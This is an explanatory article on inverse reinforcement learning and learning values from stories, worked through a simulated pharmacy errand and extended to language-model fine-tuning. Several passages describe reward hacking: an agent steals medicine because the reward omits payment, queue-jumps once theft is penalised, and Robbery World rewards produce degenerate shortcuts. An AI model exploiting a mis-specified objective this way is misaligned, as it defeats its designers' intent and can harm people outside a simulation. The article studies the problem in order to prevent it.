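# Specifying agent behaviour by example: inverse reinforcement learning and learning from stories

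## Background: showing an agent what to do, or telling it a story

An artificial agent, such as a robot or a game character, needs a specification of what its user wants. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the specification is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. The agent then looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Writing a reward function by hand takes programming skill and foresight. A person can instead give the agent examples. One kind is a demonstration, a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task in the agent's environment or a similar one. Another is a narrative exemplar, a story in ordinary language about how the task goes.

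Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains a set of demonstrations. Among the story-based methods, Quixote builds a reward from many stories and Story Shaping builds one from a single story. All of these methods respond to a difficulty with writing rewards by hand, which a very small task can illustrate.

### An errand to the pharmacy

The task is a simplified version of Pharmacy World, a simulated town that Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl built for *Learning from Stories*. In the original, the agent moves between a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy, and it can generally get an item either by dealing with the person in charge or by stealing it. The simplified version keeps the house and the pharmacy, and the agent must bring medicine home. It can buy the medicine in five steps (walk, wait, pay, take, go home) or steal it in three (walk,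 take, go home).

The standard vocabulary, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) set out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, fits the errand as follows.

- A state, s, is everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next: where the agent stands, whether it has reached the counter, whether it has paid, whether it holds the medicine.
- An action, a, is one thing the agent can do in a state, such as waiting or paying.
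- The transition model, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In the errand every action succeeds. Pharmacy World is less reliable, since a medical examination there fails a quarter of the time.
- The reward, R(s, a), is the number the agent receives for a step. The errand gives −1 for every step and +10 for arriving home with the medicine.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes.
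- A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state.

One run through the task produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The errand has no discounting (γ = 1), so the return is a plain sum of the rewards. Buying earns 10 − 5 = 5 and stealing earns 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent steals.

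Harrison and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward still to come after taking action a in state s. Early on, the agent acts largely at random and corrects its estimates from what happens. In the errand, it eventually picks up the medicine without paying, without being told that theft is possible. From that point, two steps remain, each subtracting 1 from the reward of 10, so the estimate for "take" settles at 8. The estimate for "wait" settles at 6, because four steps remain on that route. After enough practice, the agent picks the action with the higher estimate, so it takes the medicine without paying.

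### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The agent found the best policy for the reward it had. The fault lies in the reward, which has terms for the medicine and for time but none for paying. Riedl says in a comment accompanying the abstract of Riedl and Harrison's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* that theft "takes the fewest actions and uses the fewest resources", and that standard measures of success such as efficiency are not the socially best ones.

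Making the medicine more valuable does not stop the agent from stealing. If the reward is +100 instead of +10, buying earns 95 and stealing earns 97, so stealing still earns 2 more because it saves two steps. A penalty for theft works if it exceeds 2. With a penalty of 5, stealing earns only 2, but if the environment allows it, the agent may now discover that it can walk past the queue and pay at once. That route takes four steps and earns 6, one more than waiting in the queue to buy. The designer can penalise queue-jumping too, but the agent may then find another unwanted shortcut. Riedl and Harrison argue for learning values rather than programming them because programmers cannot easily list in advance every behaviour that would harm people.

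Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, a companion paper with the same main title as the Pharmacy World study, ran into the problem in a more complex setting. Their Robbery World simulates a bank robbery with a robber named John, a teller named Sally and the police, and it has 97 possible actions. They first tried two simple rewards, without any guidance from stories. The first was given when the scenario ended, and the best policy was for the police to arrive immediately and arrest John before he had touched any money. The second was given when John left the bank with the money. John then walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out, without dealing with Sally or the police. Neither reward produced a recognisable version of the intended scene, although both sound reasonable.

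*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a guided procedure for writing rewards and names three recurring failures: redundancy among the terms of the reward, reward hacking (the agent collects reward in ways that defeat its purpose), and preference misalignment (the weights on the terms do not match what people prefer). Stealing the medicine is a case of reward hacking, but it could equally count as preference misalignment, since the designer cares about payment and gave it a weight of zero. In a small environment, a patient designer can find the missing terms. But the designer tends to discover a missing term by watching an agent exploit its absence, which can do real harm outside a simulation.

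### The same errand, shown and told

A person who wants the medicine bought can skip the reward and do the errand while a recorder runs. The demonstration contains every state and every action:

| Step | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At home, no medicine | Walk to the pharmacy |
| 2 | In the pharmacy, people ahead in line, not paid | Wait |
| 3 | At the counter, not paid | Pay |
| 4 | At the counter, paid, no medicine in hand | Take the medicine |
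| 5 | At the counter, paid, medicine in hand | Go home |

The final state is "at home, paid, with the medicine". The table has no reward column because nobody wrote the rewards down. The agent has to infer the demonstrator's goal from the other two columns or act without knowing it.

The person can also tell the agent a story, such as "She went to the pharmacy, waited in line, paid and took the medicine home."

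A sentence like this takes far less effort to produce than a demonstration. A demonstrator usually has to supply a complete trajectory in the environment where the agent will act. As Harrison and colleagues point out, this requires knowing that environment, and often requires physical actions that some elderly or disabled people would find hard to perform. A storyteller needs to do neither. But the sentence isn't written in terms of the agent's actions. "Went" could mean walking or driving, and "took the medicine home" covers two separate actions in the table, taking and going home. A person or program has to supply the event correspondence, which maps events in the story to actions the agent can take. Storytellers also leave out steps that seem obvious to them and mention things that may not exist in the agent's world.

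Still, even a story as dull as this one includes what the hand-written reward missed. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl described the stories his group used as short and rather literal, such as "John walks to the bank, John stands in line waiting for the teller." He said that people who tell such stories tend to describe what should happen, with characters who stand in line, stay polite and don't steal. Although the tellers weren't trying to teach ethics, their descriptions of a trip to the bank included the accepted way to behave there.

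### Copying the demonstrator

The most direct use of a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a goal. The table above supplies the training examples, with each state as an input and the action the person took as the correct output. The learner adjusts the parameters of a policy π, often a neural network, to give the recorded actions high probability, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train programs to label photographs, and it needs no reward function or trial and error.

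On the errand, a clone that fits all five rows buys the medicine. It has no incentives, including any to steal. This is an advantage over the hand-written reward as long as the agent only encounters situations in the table.

Suppose the clone makes a small error in step 2, misjudging its position and stepping out of the line. It is now in the pharmacy, out of line, and has not paid, a state that no row of the table covers. The policy still outputs an action, because a fitted function always outputs something, but its training gives no reason to expect a sensible one. The clone may walk home without the medicine, or it may take the medicine without paying, which would look exactly like theft although no reward ever favoured it. Whatever it does, the next state is likely to be even less like those in the table.

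A photograph classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. An agent's actions, however, determine its later states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each of T steps is at most 1, then the clone's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

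One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. If the error rate is 1 in 100 and, in the worst case, a clone that has erred once never recovers, it loses about 0.15 steps on average over the five steps of the errand, which is under the bound of 0.25. If the errand is ten times as long, the average loss is about 11 steps out of 50, more than seventy times as much. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average loss over 50 steps would be half a step.

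Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the length. They also offer a remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The learner trains a policy on the expert's recordings, runs it, and collects the states it reaches. The expert then says what he or she would have done in each state. The learner adds these answers to the data, trains again, and repeats the process. In the pharmacy, the demonstrator would see the agent standing out of line and answer "rejoin the line", which would add the missing row to the table.

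With enough rounds, DAgger's guarantee improves to roughly uTε, where ε now measures errors in the states the learner visits, and u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T, but if a single error can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the improvement vanishes. DAgger also needs an expert who will keep answering questions, which demands much more of the expert than recording one trip to the pharmacy.

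The quadratic bound describes a worst case and does not predict how well behaviour cloning will work in practice. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) still lists compounding error as the classical limit of behaviour cloning, but adds that recent theory has identified settings in which guarantees need not get worse as the task gets longer. Robots that clone their demonstrators also keep observing the world while they act. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), this feedback helps a robot respond to deviations, but does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation it meets.

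*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion. A slightly misaligned grasp can lead a robot to observations absent from its training data, and the survey treats this as a limitation of all variants of behaviour cloning. Yet it also reports that policies trained on human recordings have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not, and it advises engineers to check the data's coverage and their training choices before they blame supervised learning itself. That seems right. Cloning works well where demonstrations are plentiful and the agent stays near them, but a single recorded errand falls far short of that condition.

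### What one example leaves open

Suppose the agent has one recorded purchase, or one sentence about a purchase, and should learn more from it than which five actions to repeat.

The agent would have to work out what the demonstrator intended. By buying, she gave up 2 points under the hand-written reward, so she either made a mistake or wanted something that the reward left out. But both the five recorded actions and the story fit a person who respects property, a person who fears the security camera, and a person who enjoys standing in queues.

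The agent would also have to separate what matters from what is incidental. Gammelli and colleagues count this among the central problems of imitation, because a recording contains much that has nothing to do with the task. If the demonstrator walked on the left side of the street and paid in coins, nothing in the data marks those details as less important than the payment itself. A storyteller has already done some of this sorting by choosing what to mention, but the agent isn't told how the storyteller chose.

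The agent would also have to handle changes in circumstances. Gammelli and colleagues compare two ways of learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. An agent that clones the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no example to copy at an intersection the expert never visited. An agent that infers a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets no one has shown it. Circumstances can change at the pharmacy too. An agent that copies "wait" will wait even when there is no line, and if the pharmacy is closed, neither the recording nor the story includes a step for that.

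## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

An agent that knew the demonstrator's goal could respond to a closed pharmacy by going to another one. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that goal. Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats his definition. The inputs are measurements of a person's behaviour over time, measurements of what that person could sense, and a model of the environment. The output is the reward function that the person is optimising.

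In the errand, the behaviour is the recorded purchase and the model is the rule for where each action leads. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent already knows that each step earns −1 and bringing the medicine home earns +10, but doesn't know w, the reward for committing a theft. Buying earns 5 whatever w is, and stealing earns 7 + w. Stealing therefore earns 7 for a demonstrator who doesn't mind theft (w = 0), but only 3 for one with w = −4.

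Economists have worked on much the same problem for decades under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and give an example of how inferred preferences can be used. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the tax by much, so past sales alone can't show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed what they would do under tax rates the country had never tried.

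### Which rewards make the demonstrator right

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the Q-value of its action is at least as high as that of any alternative. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simplify this condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. Such a reward is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so it drops out, and the comparison depends only on the value of the states that each action leads to.

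Those values depend on the unknown reward, but in a simple way. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, and Pₐ for the same table under some other action a. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a and in every state,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹ adds up the discounted future visits to each state under the demonstrator's policy, so multiplying it by R gives the value of every state. Multiplying those values by (P₁ − Pₐ) gives the difference in expected value between the states the demonstrator's action leads to and those the alternative leads to. The designer knows everything in the inequality except R, which enters linearly, and so can search for R with linear programming, a fast standard method for finding the best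 solution under linear constraints.

In the errand, the comparison that matters takes place inside the pharmacy, where the demonstrator waited and could have taken the medicine. Waiting has a value of 6 and taking has a value of 8 + w. The inequality is 6 ≥ 8 + w, so w must be −2 or lower. A demonstrator who dislikes theft mildly passes this test, and so does one who would pay any price to avoid it. (A reward of zero everywhere passes too, since every policy is then optimal.)

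Selecting one of these rewards with a linear programme requires a criterion that the demonstration doesn't supply. According to The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the demonstrator's action as widely as possible from the next-best one, and preferred small rewards to large ones. The programme therefore maximises the total gap between the two actions over all states, minus λ times the summed size of the rewards, where the designer sets λ. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that each reward must also be capped, because otherwise the programme could widen the gap without limit by inflating the rewards.

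If the penalty in the errand example is capped at 10, the result depends on λ. The gap is −2 − w, so making the penalty one point larger widens the gap by one point and subtracts λ from the objective. If λ is below 1, the programme returns the largest penalty allowed, w = −10. If λ is above 1, it returns the smallest penalty that satisfies the inequality, w = −2, at which buying and stealing both earn 5 and the agent has no reason to prefer buying. The demonstration established only that the penalty is at least 2, and the designer's settings determined the exact value.

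Ng and Russell gave three algorithms. One handles a finite set of states with a separate reward for each, as above. Another handles state spaces too large to list by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as the number of steps or whether a theft occurred. Both need the whole policy, meaning what the demonstrator would do in every state, but this is rarely known. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of traffic data, which contain the paths that cars took but not how each driver would respond in every situation.

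The remaining algorithm works from recorded trajectories alone. It starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for feature weights under which the recorded behaviour scores higher than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies to compare, and repeats the search for weights under which the recorded behaviour scores higher than every policy on the list. The Brown slides describe this version as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu write in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL algorithms still often hypothesise a reward, plan for it over some number of future steps, and compare the result with the expert's behaviour. The number of steps affects both the amount of computation and the accuracy of the reward.

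### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought an agent that performs as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward function, even if it never identifies that function. This is a weaker goal than finding the right reward. Their motivating example was driving, which they wrote they could do competently without being able to confidently write down a reward function for doing it well.

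They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the errand, three features are enough:

| Route | Steps | Medicine brought home | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stealing | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights form a list θ, here (−1, 10, w). A route's return is the sum of the entries in its row of the table, each multiplied by its weight in θ. If a policy acts partly at random, its row is an average over the routes it might take. Abbeel and Ng call these averages the policy's feature expectations, μ(π), with later steps discounted by γ. The expected return of any policy is θ · μ(π).

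Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal returns, whatever θ is. If the agent's feature expectations are a distance ε from the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most ε times the length of θ. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights to give θ a length of at most 1, so the agent earns at most ε less than the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, and proving this doesn't require knowing that reward.

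The algorithm that finds such an agent refines the loop from Ng and Russell:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If even the widest margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

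At the end, the designer inspects the collected policies and picks one, or lets the agent choose randomly among several at the start of each run. The random choice is weighted to bring the average features as close as possible to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng prove an upper limit on the number of rounds, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

In the errand example, suppose the first policy is to steal and the agent can dawdle for up to ten extra steps. The demonstrator's row minus the thief's row is (2, 0, −1). The widest-margin weights are proportional to this difference, so they give a reward of 2 for every step, nothing for the medicine and −1 for a theft. This is a very poor explanation of why people go to pharmacies. The best policy under these weights is to buy the medicine and dawdle for all ten steps, with features (15, 1, 0). The next weights must favour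 the demonstrator over both the thief and the dawdler, which gives a ratio of −1 per step to −12 per theft. Under these weights, buying promptly beats both alternatives, its features match the demonstrator's exactly, and the loop stops.

The weight on medicine is still zero, because every rival so far has brought the medicine home. If the agent could also stay in bed, that would now be its best policy, and another round would be needed to make the medicine count for more than five steps. So each weight is only as accurate as the comparisons with rivals require. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward and that their guarantee doesn't depend on recovering it.

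The guarantee depends on the features. Without the theft column in the table, the demonstrator's row becomes (5, 1), which an agent can match perfectly by stealing the medicine and loitering for two steps. Abbeel and Ng show that the agent's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features fail to express. They also point out that a designer could avoid this shortfall by using a separate feature for every state and action, which can express any reward. But more features generally require more demonstrations. In their tests on a simulated 128-by-128 grid, divided into 64 regions with rewards in only a few, the agent needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it in advance which regions had rewards. Even without that help, it approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than an agent that copied the expert's actions wherever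 it had seen them and acted at random elsewhere.

The other experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane. Like the driver, the learned policy had almost no collisions and spent 60% of its time in the right lane. The learned weights were negative for collisions and positive for the right lane. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm learned a positive weight for collisions, and its policy collided slightly more often than the driver had.

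These comparisons are informal, since nobody wrote down a true reward to score the policies against and the researchers chose each final policy by looking at it. But two minutes of driving was enough to convey a style, and a destructive style was learned as easily as a considerate one because feature matching does not distinguish good goals from bad ones.

### Maximum entropy: a probability for every route

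When the demonstrator is imperfect, there are usually many ways to match the features. Suppose two streets of equal length lead to the pharmacy. An agent that always takes the left street, one that always takes the right, and one that alternates all have the same number of steps, medicines and thefts. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that earlier methods had no principle for choosing among such agents. They proposed choosing the probability distribution over whole trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average features and is otherwise as spread out as possible, as measured by entropy. The resulting agent takes each street half the time, because the features are the same for both.

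In an environment where actions have certain results, the distribution that satisfies this has a simple form. The probability of a trajectory ζ is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where f(ζ) is the trajectory's row of feature counts and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each additional point of return multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

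With only the errand's two original routes, if w = 0, buying earns 5 and stealing earns 7, so the probability of buying is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁷), or 0.119. If w = −4, stealing earns 3 and the probability of buying is e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 0.881. Under this model, a demonstrator who minds theft still steals about one time in eight, a lapse that Ng and Russell's inequality would not allow.

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable, using gradient ascent on their log-probability. The gradient is the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the expected feature counts under the current weights. If the demonstrator did more of something than the model predicts, its weight goes up, and if she did less, it goes down. The recorded purchase contains no theft. At w = 0 the expected number of thefts per errand is 0.881, so the gradient for w is −0.881 and the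 penalty grows. At w = −4 the expected number is still 0.119, so the penalty grows further. When the gradient reaches zero, the agent's expected feature counts match the demonstrator's and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

For a demonstrator who never steals, the two sides are never equal. The model gives theft some probability at any finite penalty, so w drifts towards minus infinity. If the demonstrator instead stole one time in ten, the climb would end at w ≈ −4.2, where the model predicts 0.1 thefts on average. With perfect behaviour, the designer has to add a term that stops the climb. Subtracting 0.1 from the objective for every point of theft penalty, for instance, also stops it at −4.2. Ziebart and colleagues connect this kind of term to uncertainty about the features. A few recordings give only a rough estimate of the demonstrator's averages, so the model shouldn't match them exactly.

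Computing the expected feature counts takes the most computation, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the trajectories by using two passes. The first works backwards from the end of the task and, for each state, sums the exponentiated rewards of all the trajectories that could follow. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The second works forwards from the start and computes how often the agent would visit each state. Multiplying each state's features by its visit frequency and summing over states gives the expected counts.

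All this is exact only when each action's result is certain. For other environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's probability by the probabilities of its transitions, assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. This assumption does not always hold. In Pharmacy World, where medical examinations can fail, the formula can treat a lucky result as the demonstrator's choice. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the uncertainty in her choices, given what she knew when she made them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

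Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to the route choices of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS records from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted them to a road network with over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. After discarding unusable trips, they trained on a fifth of the data and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

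| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned about preferences | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Model that assigns probabilities to single actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for one reward that makes the demonstrated routes clearly better than all others, and it has trouble when drivers are inconsistent. The differences are statistically significant but not large. Most of the predictive power comes from knowing the road map and assuming drivers are in a hurry, and the learned preferences add about six percentage points. Maximum entropy has a clearer advantage in the probability it assigns to the routes drivers took, which on geometric average was almost three times as high as under the single-action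 model.

That advantage arises because models that assign probabilities one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. For example, one of three equally good routes might branch off at the first junction, while the other two separate only at the second. A model of single actions splits the probability evenly at each junction, so the early branch gets 50% and the others get 25% each. On the return journey, the junctions come in a different order, so each route's share can change. The maximum entropy model compares whole routes and gives each a third.

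### Bayesian IRL: keeping every candidate reward

Every method so far returns one list of weights or one policy. Ramachandran and Amir thought a typical set of demonstrations contained too little information to justify a single answer, and proposed returning a probability for each possible reward. Bayes' theorem gives this probability from a prior, which is how plausible each reward was before the demonstrations, and a likelihood, which is how probable the demonstrator's actions would be under each reward.

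Their likelihood is a model of noisy choice. In state s, the demonstrator takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(β · Q*(s, a))

where Q* is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The number β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random and her actions carry no information. As β grows, she picks the best action ever more reliably. They also assume that she is trying to maximise the reward, not exploring, and that her policy doesn't change over time, so the probabilities of her separate actions can simply be multiplied together.

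This is the single-action model from the taxi comparison, and it has the same flaw. The flaw has no effect in the errand because the agent has only one real choice, between waiting and taking the medicine in the pharmacy. The Q-values of those two actions differ by exactly as much as the returns of the two routes, so at β = 1 the probability of buying is again 0.119 for w = 0 and 0.881 for w = −4.

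Suppose these are the only two candidates and the agent considers them equally plausible at first. After one recorded purchase, the posterior probability of w = −4 is

0.5 × 0.881 / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881

Each purchase multiplies the odds by 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4. Three purchases multiply them by about 403, and the posterior rises to 0.998. A recorded theft divides the odds by 7.4, so one purchase and one theft cancel out, and a single lapse in the demonstrations doesn't lead the agent to discard either hypothesis.

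The agent's confidence depends heavily on β, which somebody has to choose. At β = 3, one purchase is as much evidence as three purchases at β = 1, and the agent is 99.8% sure after a single errand. At β = 0.1, one purchase raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.55. Economists use the same formula, which they call the logit model, but Rawat and Rust describe a different reason for it. The person always chooses the best option, and looks erratic because the observer can't see everything she knows. A theft in the records might then mean that the pharmacist was absent and the medicine urgent, and an agent that treats the theft as a random mistake has missed something about her preferences.

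The prior matters too. If the agent had initially believed that only one person in a hundred minds theft, a single purchase would raise the probability of w = −4 to about 7%, and three would raise it to about 80%. For larger problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the designer knows nothing, one concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter, or one with peaks at high and low rewards if the task consists of reaching a few goals. They also prove that Ng and Russell's programme is a special case. Its preference for small rewards corresponds to a particular prior concentrated near zero, and if the designer uses that prior and knows the whole optimal policy, the programme's answer is the most probable reward.

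Ramachandran and Amir show that when an agent has a distribution over rewards, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward. Before the demonstration, the average of 0 and −4 is −2, so stealing and buying both earn 5. After one demonstrated purchase, the average is −3.52, so stealing earns 3.48 and the agent buys.

With more than a handful of states, nobody can calculate the distribution directly, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples from it. It takes a random walk through possible rewards, accepting or rejecting each small change so that in the long run it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Checking a reward requires knowing the best policy for it, so PolicyWalk keeps the current best policy and updates it only when a change makes some other action better. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and deliberately imperfect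 demonstrators, the sampled average was substantially closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies lost less value. PolicyWalk is still slow because of the planning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a successor, ValueWalk, which samples possible Q-values and works out the reward from each, because this takes much less computation than working out Q-values from a reward.

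### Larger problems, and the adversarial methods

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list three limits of the original maximum entropy method: it requires known transition probabilities, assumes a linear reward, and relies on hand-designed features. Neural networks relax the second and third limits, because a network can compute a reward from raw observations and the gradient still raises that reward for demonstrated behaviour and lowers it for the agent's own. Inverse reinforcement learning can now handle very large problems when the map is known. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps, the largest published application they know of, which fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

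Robots seldom have a transition model, which predicts the results of their actions, and planning from scratch for every guess at the reward takes too long. Adversarial methods deal with both problems by training two networks against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, one network is a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the agent's. The other is the agent's policy, which earns reward for actions that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The agent learns by trial and error, so it needs no transition model, and brief updates to both networks replace the full planning step.

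GAIL returns a policy but no usable reward. Once the agent matches the demonstrator, the classifier can do no better than assign a probability of 50% to everything. An agent that used that classifier to learn the errand from scratch in a town with a different layout would get the same score for buying and stealing.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, changes the form of the classifier so that something survives. It calculates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

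exp(g) / (exp(g) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the agent's own probability of the action and g is a learned score. When the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, this equals one half, which forces exp(g) to equal π(a | s), so g is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. In the errand with w = −4, the scores for waiting and taking would be log 0.881 and log 0.119. They differ by 2, exactly the difference between earning 5 and earning 3.

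That score still mixes the reward for a step with the value of where the step leads, and only the reward carries over to a new environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split g into a reward for the state and a correction for the change in future value. They prove that this split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment meets further conditions, including that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In their tests, agents could use the recovered reward to relearn a task after the researchers had moved a wall in a maze or disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. AIRL is therefore the better choice of these two methods when the reward must work outside the training environment, although people often apply it to problems that the proof doesn't cover.

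### Demonstrations written for language models

The same vocabulary describes a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. A human-written answer is a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on such answers, is behaviour cloning applied to tokens. It has the same weakness, because the model is trained to continue text that people wrote but in use continues text that it generated itself.

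Since 2024, several groups have applied IRL to the data used for supervised fine-tuning. Their methods differ from supervised fine-tuning mainly in that they also train on the model's own output, or on an estimate of its later consequences. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Zixiang Chen and colleagues had a model answer the training prompts, then trained it to raise the probability of the human answer relative to its own. They repeated this for several rounds. The change in an answer's log-probability from one round to the next acts as an implicit reward. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning improved its average score on six standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 without new human data.

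Jiaxiang Li and colleagues, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, also from 2024, showed that this procedure is a special case of maximum entropy IRL. The difference between demonstrated and expected feature counts becomes the difference between human and sampled answers. They trained models of about 1 and 7 billion parameters with explicit and implicit rewards, and reported that training with either kind of reward beat supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

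Sampling from the model during training takes a lot of compute. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues avoid it with a method that treats the model's token scores as Q-values. They add a term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss that makes the scores of successive tokens consistent, so that training on one token takes account of those that follow. The method can run on a fixed set of human answers. They stress that the models fine-tuned this way kept more variety in their answers than the supervised ones, while doing as well or better on the tasks.

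*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also returns to the adversarial idea, using it for reasoning tasks where no program is available to check the answer. A critic compares an expert's answer with the model's to identify the expert's, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. The method outperformed other methods that don't use a checker on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry.

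These results support the claim that demonstrations contain more information than supervised fine-tuning extracts. They are weaker evidence that the rewards capture what the writers wanted. A reward trained to separate human answers from a model's can use any difference between them, including length and wording, and a higher benchmark score doesn't show which differences it used. Training also takes more computation, since most of these methods generate text, train a second model, or both.

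Another difficulty is that the demonstrations come from many people, and some of them are bad. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that likelihood-based methods tend to give a higher reward to frequent behaviour, whether or not it is good. In the errand example, if seven of the ten recordings show theft, maximum entropy IRL fits w ≈ −1.2. Stealing then earns a reward of about 5.8, compared with 5 for buying, so the agent steals even if all ten people regard theft as wrong.

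Kim and colleagues replace the model of noisy choice with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit. In the example, a buyer earns 5 and a thief earns 7 + w. If the designer declares the buyer to be within 1 point of the best, then w ≤ −1. Declaring the thief to be within 3 points requires w ≥ −5. The two records together confine w to between −5 and −1, and the thief's record stops the penalty from growing without limit. In experiments on a small grid and on fine-tuning language models, they report better results than the likelihood-based and ranking-based methods they compared.

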